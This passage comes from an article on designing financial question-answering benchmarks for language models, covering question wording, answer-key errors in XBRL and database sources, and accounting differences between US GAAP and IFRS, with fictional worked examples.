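Leaving out the unit makes answers hard to score. "1,284 million" and "1,284,000,000" are the same amount, but a scorer that compares digits with a reference answer of 1,284 would reject the second. One that ignores scale would accept both, but also a wrong answer such as "1,284 thousand". If the model replies "1,284" with no unit, the figure could be in millions or thousands.

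A year alone may not identify the period. Daloopa's database, which Kim and Huang used, labels the twelve months from April 2022 to March 2023 as fiscal 2022, but many people would call them fiscal 2023. A question that uses only the database label can therefore refer to the wrong year. Including the period's end date avoids this. For balance-sheet items such as total assets, the correct wording is "as of 31 December 2025", not "during 2025".

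Kim and Huang's question about Covestro, a German chemicals company, includes all the necessary details. It specifies inventories of raw materials and supplies on the consolidated balance sheet, the year-end date and an answer in millions of euros. Shah and colleagues left the unit and consolidation level open when they asked, "What was the revenue of {company_name} in financial year {financial_year}?" They chose simple wording because ordinary investors ask questions like this, and they used software to convert the replies to millions of dollars. This is reasonable for measuring what such users receive, but some of the errors counted may be differences in interpretation.

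The name of the item can be vague too. Spörer first asked for "key financial figures and metrics", but later listed the kinds of figure he wanted instead, because people and models could differ on what was "key". For tagged facts, the tester should compare the official concept name with the label on the page. If Harrow's income statement uses the label "net sales", a question about "revenue" also tests whether the model can match two terms that can mean the same thing.

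### Choosing pages and adding questions with no answer

Nandula gave the model three pages with each question: the page containing the answer, an adjacent page, and a randomly chosen distractor to make the right page harder to find. Nandula shuffled the pages so the model could not succeed by always using the first.

A random page is often an easy distractor. For example, a page on pension obligations is unlikely to mislead a model asked about revenue. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar facts recur across sections of a filing, across years and in the filings of comparable companies. A harder version of Harrow's question could include the segment table or the income statement from the previous year's report. The question would then have to identify the right filing clearly, or the distractor could supply a second answer.

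Cutting a filing into pages can remove information that a question depends on. After running his tests, Nandula found 30 answerable questions for which the answer page did not state the units. Leaving them out changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points. A tester can still prevent the problem by adding the page with the caption that gives the units, or by stating the scale separately.

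In Nandula's eighth group, the requested figure is absent from all three pages, and the correct response is "not found". Without such questions, a model that always produces a number would never lose marks for inventing one.

A model can still find or calculate Harrow's revenue after its income statement is removed if another page mentions "$1.28 billion" or shows segment revenues of $812 million and $472 million, which add up to the total. The tester should search the remaining pages for the figure at different scales and levels of rounding, and tell the model whether it may calculate an answer. Searching only the tags is not enough, because some figures may be untagged.

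A reported zero is also different from a missing figure. Nair and Shraga's annotators recorded short-term debt as zero where a passage said that no commercial paper (a form of short-term borrowing) was outstanding, and used "NOT_FOUND" where the passage did not support a value. An answer key that recorded missing figures as zero would mark models correct for inventing zeros.

### Reviewing and freezing the set

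Before the main tests, Nandula had Anthropic's Claude, an AI assistant, compare samples of 100 questions with the filings. He required at least 98 questions in each sample to be acceptable.

| Round | Acceptable questions out of 100 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | Nandula revised the question-building software |
| 2 | 76 | He revised it again |
| 3 | 96 | He revised it again |
| 4 | 98 | He froze the set |

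The failures in the first three rounds came from the wording of the questions. The assistant judged all 400 answers it reviewed to be correct. This is to be expected with tagged data, because the company supplies the value, period and unit, but the tester has to put them into a sentence. The fall from 87 to 76 is slightly larger than chance would usually produce between two samples of this size, so the first revision may have made the wording worse.

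The final sample of 100 questions had two failures, which is encouraging, but by the usual statistical calculation that result is compatible with between about 93% and 99% of the whole set being acceptable. At the lower end, about 70 of the 1,000 questions would be faulty. Repeating the review until a sample passes also makes the last result look a little better than it should.

Using an AI assistant as the reviewer is a more serious weakness. Claude also helped to write the code, so it could easily have accepted wording it had already misunderstood. Nandula did not independently verify the full sample. The 30 questions without units on the answer page suggest that the review missed something, since a sample of 100 would contain about three on average. The assistant compared questions with the rendered filing, where the caption may have been visible on another page, so a reviewer should be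 given the same pages that the model will be given.

For their multilingual test, Qian and colleagues had two financial experts independently review a tenth of the items and then discuss their disagreements. This costs more, but it also shows how often two competent people read the same item differently. A sensible compromise is to have an AI assistant check every question for obvious faults and people check a smaller sample.

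Nandula froze the set with a SHA-256 fingerprint, a string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in a question would produce a different string, so anyone with the published fingerprint can check that they have the same version. The fingerprint does not prove when he made the file. Nandula kept his protocol in version control, but he later rewrote the history to edit some details, and he acknowledges that its timestamps are not independent evidence. Depositing the fingerprint with an outside registry before the tests would have provided that evidence.

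Faults will still turn up after the freeze. The tester should keep the original set, list the faulty questions and publish the scores with and without them, as Nandula did for the 30 questions. Correcting the file under the same name would make earlier and later scores look comparable when they are not.

### What scale buys

Once the templates work, adding filings takes very little work. Using 26 items from each of 5,000 reports gives up to 130,000 questions, or somewhat fewer because not every company reports every item. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, the margin of error from random sampling is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.2 with 130,000, assuming the questions are independent. Questions from the same report are not fully independent, so the real gain in precision is smaller. A large set also contains enough questions to compare accuracy across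 industries, company sizes or individual items.

Generating more questions does not correct a faulty template. If one of the 26 templates omits the unit, the same fault appears in up to 5,000 questions and could move the overall score by almost four points, many times the apparent margin of error. If all the templates use the wrong fiscal-year label, the fault can affect every company whose fiscal year does not end in December. A large number of questions also does not guarantee variety. Shah and colleagues' 197,011 questions all come from one template and are all about revenue.

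The tester should review a sample from every template, because a single sample from the whole set could contain very few questions from some templates. Reading 20 questions from each of 26 templates means checking 520 in all. If a fault affects 15% of a template's questions, a random sample of 20 will include at least one faulty question about 96% of the time.

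## Finding errors in the answer key

An answer key drawn from audited reports can still contain errors. The company may mislabel a figure, a database may alter it, or someone copying it may misread the table. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, even a few wrong entries in the key can account for most of the model's apparent mistakes.

The table shows seven ways in which a key for Harrow Tools' 2025 report could go wrong, in millions of dollars.

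| Problem | What happened | Key | Printed in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept | The preparer tagged gross profit as operating profit | 484 | 150 |
| Wrong sign | The preparer omitted the sign attribute for a net loss | 37 | −37 |
| Wrong scale | The preparer entered a scale of 3 instead of 6 for revenue | 1.284 | 1,284 |
| Wrong period | The preparer gave 2024 revenue the 2025 dates | 1,190 | 1,284 |
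| Standardisation | A database took depreciation out of the cost of goods sold | 740 | 800 |
| Restatement | The tester took 2025 revenue from the 2026 report | 1,270 | 1,284 |
| Misreading | An annotator copied hand-tools revenue as total revenue | 812 | 1,284 |

The values 740 and 1,270 may be suitable for other purposes, but they are wrong answers to a question about the figures in the 2025 report.

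Real filings contain the same kinds of mistake. XBRL International's *Data-Quality Corner* (2023) reports that in August 2019 the SEC told Compass Diversified Holdings it had used the wrong tag for its total net deferred tax liability. *The Lessons of Structured Data*, a speech by an SEC commissioner, says some users have found material error rates even in the tags for revenue, net income and assets.

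### What automated rules catch

XBRL US, a non-profit organisation that supports the format in the United States, has a Data Quality Committee that writes free automated checks for tagged filings. By October 2026 the committee had approved 202 of them, according to XBRL US's *SEC Reporting*. Many test relationships that should hold in any company's accounts. XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules* includes these:

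- Total assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity.
- Items on a fixed list must not have negative values.
- Dates may fall after the end of the reporting period only for a few kinds of fact, such as forecasts.
- Amounts for shorter periods must add up consistently to those for longer ones.
- A figure tagged for the whole company must match the same figure where it appears in a table with breakdowns.

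Other rules test whether a number is a plausible size. One rule compares two counts of a company's shares and reports an error if either is more than 100 times the other. Another flags percentages above 1,000%, which usually appear because somebody entered 11 instead of 0.11 for 11%.

A scale error that affects a whole filing is harder to detect, because assets still equal liabilities plus equity when every figure is a thousand times too small. XBRL US's *Balance Sheet Numerical Scaling* (2024) describes the committee's rule for this case, which applies to the SEC's larger classes of company and reports an error if no value on the balance sheet exceeds $1 million. If Harrow had assets of $900 million and tagged them in thousands instead of millions, the machine value would be $900,000 and the rule would catch the error. If it had assets of $1.5 billion, the same mistake would give a machine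 value of $1.5 million and the filing would pass. A tester who compared the tag with the caption on the page would catch both errors.

Tighter limits would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. A similar rule in XBRL US's *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025) checks the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. For small companies, it normally treats a value above $250 million as an error. The committee had to make an exception for values of up to $700 million at companies with revenue below $100 million, because some small companies are worth that much.

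The rules therefore miss many mistakes that produce believable numbers, such as a revenue figure of $1,190 million with the wrong year attached. XBRL International's *Making a difference* (2022) acknowledges that validation rules cannot detect every error. The rules can also report an error where there is none. In XBRL US's notes of a March 2025 meeting with SEC staff, Campbell Pryde of the committee said that testing sometimes reveals unusual cases where this happens, and he recommended using a new rule for a year before the SEC adopts it.

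EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, checks filings against some of the committee's rules (60 in the 2025 set) and warns the company when a filing breaks one. According to SEC staff, a warning does not cause EDGAR to remove the data, as a more serious XBRL error does. An accepted filing can therefore contain a mistake that EDGAR has already flagged.

### How many filings contain errors

In *FINTAGGING*, Wang and colleagues call tagging "largely manual and error-prone" and cite the March 2024 meeting between XBRL US's Data Quality Committee and SEC staff. According to the meeting notes, *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024), about 6,500 of the roughly 33,000 filings that used US accounting rules in 2023 had at least one error under the committee's rules. The total number of errors must have been at least as large. The 33,000 filings must also include quarterly reports, since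 only 7,243 issuers filed a 10-K that year.

Smaller companies accounted for about 4,300 of the 6,500. Among filings that used International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules in force in many other countries, about 390 of 1,100 had errors. That is 35%, compared with 20% of filings under the US rules, even though the committee had only about 30 checks for IFRS filings and 120 for the others. One possible reason, according to the notes, is that EDGAR does not warn companies when they fail the IFRS checks.

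A 20% error rate for filings means that one in five filings contains at least one error. The share of wrong figures can be much lower. The 10-K filings in *FINTAGGING* have about 1,840 tagged numbers each, so a single mistake would affect about 0.05% of the numbers in a typical filing.

Later figures count errors instead of filings. According to XBRL US's notes of the September 2024 meeting, five rules accounted for 10,583 errors in the first half of that year. This was over 35% of the total, which implies fewer than about 30,200 errors in all. The notes also say that errors continued to fall. The committee wants to start recording how many filings are tested against each rule and how many pass, which would make the rates easier to interpret.

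Many of these errors would not put a wrong number in an answer key. The most frequent, with 3,257 cases, concerns extension concepts for earnings per share. An unnecessary extension concept is more likely to make a search for standard concepts miss a fact than to produce a wrong number. The next most frequent, with 2,542 cases, concerns how companies arrange items in the cash flow statement, and by March 2025 the committee had traced most of these cases to one service provider. A company can arrange the items wrongly and still tag the right amount for cash from operations.

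*FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,545 of the committee's error messages about 372 companies. Three of the nine most common error types concern values or sums, including wrong negative values, and these three made up 830 messages, or 18% of the total. Some of the other types can indicate a wrongly chosen concept, so 18% is a rough estimate of the share of messages that matter to a tester who needs correct amounts. XBRL US publishes its results by company, so a tester can look up the filings in a sample before using them.

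### When a database or a later report changes the figure

Compustat's staff standardise company accounts by reading the filings and combining the disclosed amounts according to a private manual. Du, Huddart and Jiang (2021), in *Lost in Standardization*, compared the results with the original XBRL data for 19,615 company-years from 2012 to 2018. Total assets did not differ significantly on average. Most of the components of accruals did. (Accruals are, roughly, the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash.)

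When Du and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by their accruals, the filings and Compustat put about 32% of them in different groups. An investment strategy based on the filings earned 0.67% a month, while the same strategy based on Compustat earned 0.30%, which was not significantly different from zero. A smaller gap remained when they used Compustat's unrestated figures, so restatements seem to explain only part of the disagreement. A gap also remained when they excluded filings that broke the Data Quality Committee's rules on the relevant items. The published version, *Lost in standardization* (2023), reports that FactSet, a competing database, often differs from the filings more than Compustat does.

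The size of these differences depends on the item. In *A wrench in the COGS*, Bostwick, Lambert and Donelan (2016) found that between 2008 and 2011, Compustat's cost of goods sold was on average 7.5% lower than the reported figure, and its gross margin was 14.3% higher. Depreciation accounts for most of the difference. If Harrow includes $60 million of depreciation in its $800 million cost of goods sold, a database that removes it shows $740 million, and gross profit rises from $484 million to $544 million.

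A tester who has to use such a database should therefore prefer totals such as assets, and compare a sample of every other item with the filings. The tester should also check empty fields. Compustat has codes for items that were insignificant or that the company combined with another item, but in one sample only about 1.2% of missing research and development figures had the "insignificant" code.

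A company may restate a figure to correct a mistake, to move an amount from one line to another, as Apple did with its financing cash flows, or to apply a new accounting rule to earlier years. Du and colleagues used the latest filing available on the date of each simulated investment, which is sensible because an investor would have used it too. But for a question about the original report, taking a restated figure from a later filing would put the wrong answer in the key.

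The tester can find restated items fairly easily by checking whether the following year's filing gives a different value for the same concept and period. If a closed-book question about a restated item doesn't name a filing, the tester should accept both figures or drop the question. Restated items can be useful in open-book tests, because a model that is given Harrow's 2025 report and answers $1,270 million probably got the later figure from its training data.

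### Errors by human annotators

Spörer revised 82 reference answers, 2.8% of the total, for the second version of his test, Financial Touchstone. Of these, 67 were incomplete and 15 were unsupported. He found them by running several models on the questions and reading every case in which an LLM judge marked a model wrong. This check could not find faulty answers that all the models had matched, so others may remain.

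Spörer's human baseline is 82.8% accuracy, with a 2.8% rate of unsupported claims, which shows how unreliable one careful person's answers can be. It does not mean that 17% of his key is wrong, because he resolved disagreements between annotators and corrected the key afterwards. Two people independently answered 46 of the questions, and he found the results consistent with the baseline. A sample that small can confirm the baseline only loosely, because 38 correct answers out of 46 (83%) would be compatible with a true rate between 69% and 91%.

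Annotators made the most mistakes on questions about business segments. Companies often divide their business by product, region and type of customer at once, and annotators listed only one of these breakdowns or mistook a segment's figures for the whole company's. They also missed headers and footnotes when a table continued from an earlier page. Some went straight to the primary statements and overlooked the company's summary page of key figures.

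The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 88.4%. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models' scores exclude questions for which retrieval failed, whereas the annotators had to find the information themselves. Even so, once models read as well as annotators, a tester cannot assume that the model is wrong whenever its answer differs from an annotator's.

Older public tests have more serious problems. Annotators for *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) examined 1,330 questions from four sets, two of them derived from *FinQA* and *TAT-QA*.

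| Test set | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | Share revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 14.2% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 9.7% |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 14.9% |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 30.0% |
| All four | 1,330 | 95 | 113 | 15.6% |

7.1% of the answers were wrong, and another 8.5% of the questions were unclear or lacked the information needed to answer them. In one question, "the range of" a set of values could mean either 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference between them, 10.87. The annotators also filled in missing steps in the worked solutions.

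DeepSeek-V3's score on CodeFinQA rose from 61.8% to 85.4% after the revision. Corrections cannot explain all of this 23.7-point rise, because Tang and colleagues changed only 14.2% of the questions. They also specified the units, signs and decimal places that answers should have, which probably made it easier to answer in the expected form. They tightened the tolerance from 1% to 0.2% as well, which can only have lowered scores.

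The revision also reversed the order of two models. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, was 0.9 points behind V3 on the old version of CodeFinQA and 2.0 points ahead on the new one. These gaps are 7 and 16 questions out of 795, so chance could account for much of the reversal. On FinanceMath, where the annotators revised 30% of the questions, R1's lead grew from 12.5 points to 24. This is stronger evidence that a poor answer key and loose scoring can hide a real difference between models.

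### How errors in the key change a score

Let *e* be the share of the key that is wrong by more than the tolerance, and *A* the model's accuracy on the questions whose reference answers are right. If the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, its measured accuracy *M* is

$$M = A(1-e)$$

An accurate answer key matters more as models improve. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that is 99% accurate scores 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.0%, and the key causes nearly two-thirds of its apparent errors. A model that is 80% accurate scores 78.4% with the same key, which causes only about 7% of its apparent errors.

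| True accuracy | Key 1% wrong | Key 2% wrong | Key 7% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| 95% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 88.4% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| 100% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |

Under this assumption every model loses the same proportion of its score, so the order of the models stays the same. The assumption fails when a model makes the same mistakes as the key. Suppose it reproduces the key's wrong answer on a share *s* of the faulty questions. Then

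$$M = A(1-e) + se$$

If *e* is 2%, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98.0%. A second model that is right on 99% of the questions with a correct key answer and repeats all of the key's errors scores 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.02 = 99.0%. It ranks above the perfect model, although its true accuracy is 97.0%.

A model's answer and the key are likely to share an error when both draw on the same source or when the report is easy to misread. A model may have learned adjusted figures in training from the same database that supplied the key. An annotator and a model may both mistake a segment's revenue for the whole company's. If a tester uses a language model to write or check the key, as Nandula did with Claude, related models may repeat its misreadings.

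The tester usually has to estimate *e* from a sample. If reviewers check *n* answers and find a share *p* wrong, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions that works well for rare events, is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Finding two errors in a sample of 100 answers gives a range of roughly 0.6% to 7% for the key's error rate, so a perfect model could score between 93% and 99.4%. If the sample contained no errors, up to 3.7% of the key could still be wrong. Finding 20 errors in 1,000 answers gives a much narrower range of 1.3% to 3.1%.

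### An audit routine

Testers should do the easiest checks before anyone reads a filing. They run the Data Quality Committee's rules, compare each tag with the printed number and caption, and look for a changed value in the next year's report. People can then concentrate on mistakes that software is unlikely to find.

For the manual review, the tester should draw a stratified sample that covers each type of item, size of company, question template and source of answers. In *FINTAGGING*, Wang and colleagues limited the number of examples from each company, then added examples until the sample covered every concept in their data. The resulting sample had 928 passages of text and 1,021 tables. Such a sample is good for finding problems with rare concepts, but the tester needs to weight its results to estimate the error rate of the whole set.

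Two reviewers should answer each sampled question independently, using the pages the model will see, without looking at the key. A third, more experienced person should settle disagreements. *FINTAGGING* used two junior analysts and a senior one, but they checked existing answers instead of writing their own. They agreed on 96% of their verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and its maximum is 1.

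Two reviewers can agree that an answer is wrong, so high agreement alone does not show that a key is accurate. If the analysts gave yes-or-no verdicts and rejected answers at about the same rate, the two figures together imply that each rejected around 12% of the answers. The rejection rate is therefore worth publishing alongside the agreement rate.

After a trial run, the tester should also review every question that several strong models miss, especially if models from different developers give the same answer. If three of them give Harrow's revenue as $1,284 million and the key has $1.284 million, the key is probably wrong. This review is efficient, but it finds only the errors that lower scores.

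Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 30 of the reference answers are wrong. On 20 of those 30, the model gives the correct answer and loses a mark. On the other 10, it gives the same wrong answer as the one in the key and gains a mark.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer is right | 920 | 50 |
| Reference answer is wrong | 10 | 20 |

The model's initial score is 93.0%, one point below its true accuracy of 94.0%. A tester who reviews only the 70 answers marked wrong will re-mark 20 of them as correct and report 95.0%, which is one point too high.

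To remove this bias, the tester has to check the answers marked right just as carefully. Reviewing all 930 may take too much work, but the tester can check a random 200 and expect to find about two faulty ones. Two in the sample would imply about 9 in the whole group and a corrected score of 94.1%. The Wilson interval runs from about 3 to 33 faulty answers, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 91.7% to 94.7%. Reviewers should receive the two groups mixed together and without the models' answers, since a reviewer who knows that three models disagreed with the key will look harder for a mistake in it.

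## Allowing for different accounting standards and company reporting choices

A model can read a report correctly and still disagree with an accurate answer key, because the same label can refer to different amounts. For example, how a company calculates operating profit depends on the accounting standard it follows and on choices the standard leaves open. A tester who ignores this will count differences in accounting as model errors.

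The two main sets of accounting rules are US GAAP and IFRS, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. Some countries have their own standards. Vietnamese companies, for instance, follow a national standard that only partly matches IFRS, according to *FinStat2SQL* (2025), which describes a system for querying financial statements in ordinary language.

### One lease under two standards

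Harrow Tools reports under US GAAP. Suppose that it rents warehouses for $100 million a year on a five-year lease, and that Lindqvist Tools, a fictional Finnish company, has exactly the same business but reports under IFRS. A tester asks for each company's EBITDA, which stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. (Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of an asset over the years in which a company uses it.)

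Harrow's lease is an operating lease under US GAAP, so the whole $100 million is an operating expense and reduces EBITDA. Lindqvist applies IFRS 16, the lease standard in force since 2019, and treats the lease much as if it had borrowed money to buy an asset. It records depreciation on the asset and interest on the debt instead of rent. EBITDA excludes both, so Lindqvist's EBITDA is $100 million higher than Harrow's.

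The size of the debt is the value today of the five payments. If the interest rate is 5% and each payment falls at the end of the year, then in millions of dollars

$$\frac{100}{1.05}+\frac{100}{1.05^{2}}+\dots+\frac{100}{1.05^{5}}=432.9$$

Yearly depreciation is a fifth of this, 86.6, and interest in the first year is 5% of it, 21.6.

| First year, $ million | Harrow (US GAAP) | Lindqvist (IFRS) |
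|---|---|---|
| Profit before rent, depreciation and interest | 310.0 | 310.0 |
| Rent | −100.0 | None |
| **EBITDA** | **210.0** | **310.0** |
| Depreciation of owned assets | −60.0 | −60.0 |
| Depreciation of leased warehouses | None | −86.6 |
| **Operating profit** | **150.0** | **163.4** |
| Interest on the lease | None | −21.6 |
| **Profit before tax** | **150.0** | **141.8** |

A model that answers 210 for Harrow and 310 for Lindqvist is correct, but a tester would be wrong to conclude from these figures that Lindqvist is the more profitable company. Both companies record a total lease cost of $500 million over five years, with Lindqvist recording more of it in the early years, when the interest is highest.

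The comparison follows the IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016), which the board published shortly before the final US standard. Deloitte's *Differences Between U.S. GAAP and IFRS Accounting Standards* confirms that the final standard kept a constant yearly expense for operating leases.

The cash flow statements differ too. Harrow deducts the full $100 million payment from operating cash flow. Lindqvist puts the $78.4 million that repays debt under financing activities, and current IFRS allows it to put the $21.6 million of interest under operating, investing or financing activities. Its operating cash flow is $78.4 million or $100 million higher than Harrow's, depending on where it puts the interest, although both companies paid the same cash on the same dates.

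On the balance sheet, both companies owe $354.6 million on the lease after a year. Harrow values the leased warehouses at the same $354.6 million, but Lindqvist values them at $346.4 million, because US companies generally write down such assets more slowly at first. The IASB expected this difference to be small for most companies. Ratios can differ much more. Harrow's lease debt is 1.7 times its EBITDA, and Lindqvist's is 1.1 times.

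Revenue and total cash flow are the same under both lease rules, so a test limited to those items avoids this problem. A test that takes EBITDA from a commercial database may still be affected. *How do you account for the impact of IFRS16 on EBITDA*, from the data provider Gain.pro, explains that the company uses each business's own accounting treatment and does not adjust the figures to a single standard.

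### What IFRS 18 changes

Two companies that use IFRS can also calculate operating profit differently. Until now IFRS has not specified a structure for the income statement, as FM magazine's *New IFRS standard aims to improve corporate reporting* explains. One company may include its share of a joint venture's profit in operating profit, while another reports it below operating profit.

The IASB's new standard, *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, requires companies to show two defined subtotals: operating profit, and profit before financing and income taxes. It replaces the current rules for annual periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier. A company whose year ends in December must first apply it in its 2027 annual report.

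IFRS 18 does not change how companies recognise or measure income and costs, as the accounting firm BDO notes in *IFRS 18*. Lindqvist will therefore still record depreciation and interest on its warehouses, and its EBITDA will still be $100 million above Harrow's. However, the standard removes the choice of where to put interest in the cash flow statement, according to IFRS Community's *Transition to IFRS 18*.

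The change creates two problems for an answer key. First, reports for 2027 must include comparative figures for 2026, so a company's operating profit for 2026 may differ between its 2026 and 2027 reports. Second, reports for the same year can follow different rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has published a taxonomy for 2026 statements with separate versions for the old and new rules (ESMA, 2026). A tester should record which version each company used and name the report in any question about operating profit.

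### Variation within one standard

A test that uses only American filings still has to deal with ambiguous labels. In *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, an article for XBRL International, Fastabend (2026) describes a tool he built to answer questions about three years of SEC data from 100 large companies. Fastabend runs the unit that collects XBRL data at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. When he asked the tool five times, "Are there companies where revenue increased but net income decreased in 2024?", it gave five different answers.

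Fastabend suspected that the model had invented figures, but the values in the answers matched disclosures in his database. He found that the US taxonomy has 80 concepts related to revenue. The question did not specify one, so the model apparently chose a different concept each time. He added software that selects a concept before the model queries the data, and repeated questions then produced the same answer, which supports his explanation. Consistent answers could still be wrong, because the software might always select the wrong concept. Fastabend has no background in finance and doesn't claim that the answers were correct.

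Suppose Harrow earns $1,240 million in revenue from selling tools to customers and $44 million from renting them out. The sales figure is reported under the concept for revenue from contracts with customers, and the total of $1,284 million under the general revenue concept. Both count as revenue, so a question about "revenue growth" could refer to either.

Extension concepts are harder to compare because each belongs to a single company. If Harrow creates a concept for income from tool subscriptions, nobody can look up the same concept for a competitor. Some researchers, including Sharma and colleagues, leave extension concepts out of their tests. Others have tried to match them to standard concepts. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier project that compared the wording of nearly 200,000 extension concepts, from filings made between 2009 and 2022, with that of standard concepts. It found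 plausible matches for a substantial share, but the amounts can still differ if the company excludes something that the standard concept includes.

A company can also define its own performance measures. Suppose Harrow spent $25 million closing a factory and reports "adjusted EBITDA" of $235 million, which leaves out this cost. Lindqvist might also leave out the cost of paying employees in shares. Such measures often appear outside the audited statements and can make results look better, according to FM magazine's *IFRS 18*. The new standard will require companies to disclose some of them in the financial statements, which should make them easier to check, but each company will still choose its own definitions.

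Several other choices can produce two defensible answers. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Choice | In the report | Possible answers | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year | Year ended 31 January 2026 | Some call this 2025, others 2026 | Give the end date |
| Currency | Revenue of €900 million | €900 million, or an amount in dollars | Ask for the currency of the report |
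| Sign | Equipment purchases of (85) | −85 or 85 | Ask how much the company spent |
| Indian units | Revenue of ₹1,284 crore | 1,284 crore or 12,840 million | State the unit |
| Number format | "1.284" in a Greek report | 1,284 or 1.284 | State the number format |

Fiscal years matter most when a question compares companies. If one company's year runs from April 2025 to March 2026 and another's is the calendar year 2025, the two periods share only nine months. The model can use the end date to choose the right figure, but the periods are still not comparable. Qian and colleagues avoided the problem by using only reports for the year to 31 December 2025, which excluded a large French company whose year ends in June.

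A company's home country does not always determine the currency it reports in. Three of the 30 English-language reports that Qian and colleagues collected from EU countries are in US dollars. Converting between currencies also requires choosing an exchange rate. Revenue of €900 million is $990 million at an average rate of $1.10 to the euro, but $1,053 million at a year-end rate of $1.17. There is little reason to ask for conversion unless the test is meant to cover it.

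A figure can have a different sign in the printed report than in its XBRL tag because an XBRL concept can include a direction. A cash flow statement may print equipment purchases as (85) to show that cash went out. The concept is a payment, so its tagged value is a positive 85. A scorer that compares the model's answer of −85 with the tag would mark a correct reading wrong. Models also make errors on direction. When Qian and colleagues asked for the normal accounting side of each concept, debit or credit, eight of the stronger models were right for 80.6–95.7% of the financial figures they had identified. The same models were at least 98.4% accurate on whether a figure applied to a date or to a period.

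Indian reports commonly use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). Revenue of ₹1,284 crore is ₹12.84 billion, or 12,84,00,00,000 in Indian notation. A model that treats crore as million gives an answer ten times too small. A scorer that checks only for errors of a factor of a thousand will not classify this as a scale error.

### How much of a report the tags cover

Harrow's $812 million of hand-tools revenue has its own tag in the segment note. Lindqvist's report uses the European format, ESEF, which requires individual tags mainly in the primary statements. A comparable figure in that report would be inside a block of text, and the tester would have to find it by hand.

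The difference can distort comparisons between countries. If a tester generates questions from all the available tags, the American questions will include many obscure figures from the notes, while the European ones will mostly concern familiar items such as total assets. A higher score on the European reports may then be due entirely to easier questions. The tester can limit both sets of questions to the primary statements or have people write questions about the European notes. Spörer used answers written by people for all his reports, so his comparison of American reports with others does not depend on tag coverage.

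A missing tag does not show that a number is unimportant. Qian and colleagues left 2,244 untagged amounts unscored because some could be financial figures inside block-tagged notes. Counting every untagged amount as non-financial would have penalised models for correctly identifying those figures.

European tags also contain errors. National regulators examined the tagging of 613 companies and took action in 13% of cases, according to XBRL International's *ESMA takes stock of corporate reporting enforcement across the EEA*. Common faults included overly broad concepts and tags in the statements that did not match those in the notes. Most actions required a correction only in future filings, so the faulty tags will often remain in the reports a tester downloads.

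In December 2024, ESMA opened a consultation on changing how companies tag their notes. CtrlPrint's *ESMA updates on ESEF* describes the first step, which would require a separate tag for each table. That would help software find the right table, but the numbers in it would still not be tagged individually.

### Recognising a concept and finding all its figures

MultiFinGround, the multilingual test that Qian and colleagues published in October 2026, measures whether models can match accounting concepts across languages. Each of its 90 companies appears in only one language (30 each in English, French and Greek), so the test does not compare translations of the same text. Tags link the numbers across languages, so if three companies each tag a number as revenue, those numbers represent the same IFRS concept even if the row labels differ.

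The main part of the test has 521 groups of excerpts covering 187 shared concepts. Each group contains an English, a French and a Greek excerpt, and the models never see the tags. For each group, a model performs two separate tasks:

- **Recognition:** The model sees marked numbers and chooses the concept they share from four options.
- **Selection:** The model receives the name of the concept and must find every figure that expresses it. On average there are 7.8 such figures among 40.6 candidates.

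Qian and colleagues tested 15 models. The eight they call reference models recognised the concept 97.3–99.4% of the time, but missed at least one figure in 26.6–41.9% of the groups they had recognised.

| Model | Concept recognised | Missed at least one figure in a recognised group | Invalid selection answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 99.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.3% | 29.0% | 0% |
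| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 98.5% | 31.8% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.8% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.4% | 34.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5% | 36.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.3% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.5% | 41.9% | 34% |

The worst result, from Qwen3.8-27B, is misleading because the model often reached its output limit before giving an answer, and the scoring counts an unfinished answer as missing every figure. By a rough calculation, it missed a figure in only about 12% of the groups it finished, though the unfinished groups may have been harder. Without the two models that had this problem, the range is 26.6–38.5%.

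The settings probably affected the other results too. The researchers ran the four models they accessed through commercial services (GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A user who left it on might get more complete answers.

Between 88.5% and 100% of the figures the models selected were correct, depending on the model and language, but the models found only 51.6–83.5% of the figures they should have. Seven of the eight models found the smallest share in Greek. The Greek companies were generally smaller than the others, so language may not be the cause.

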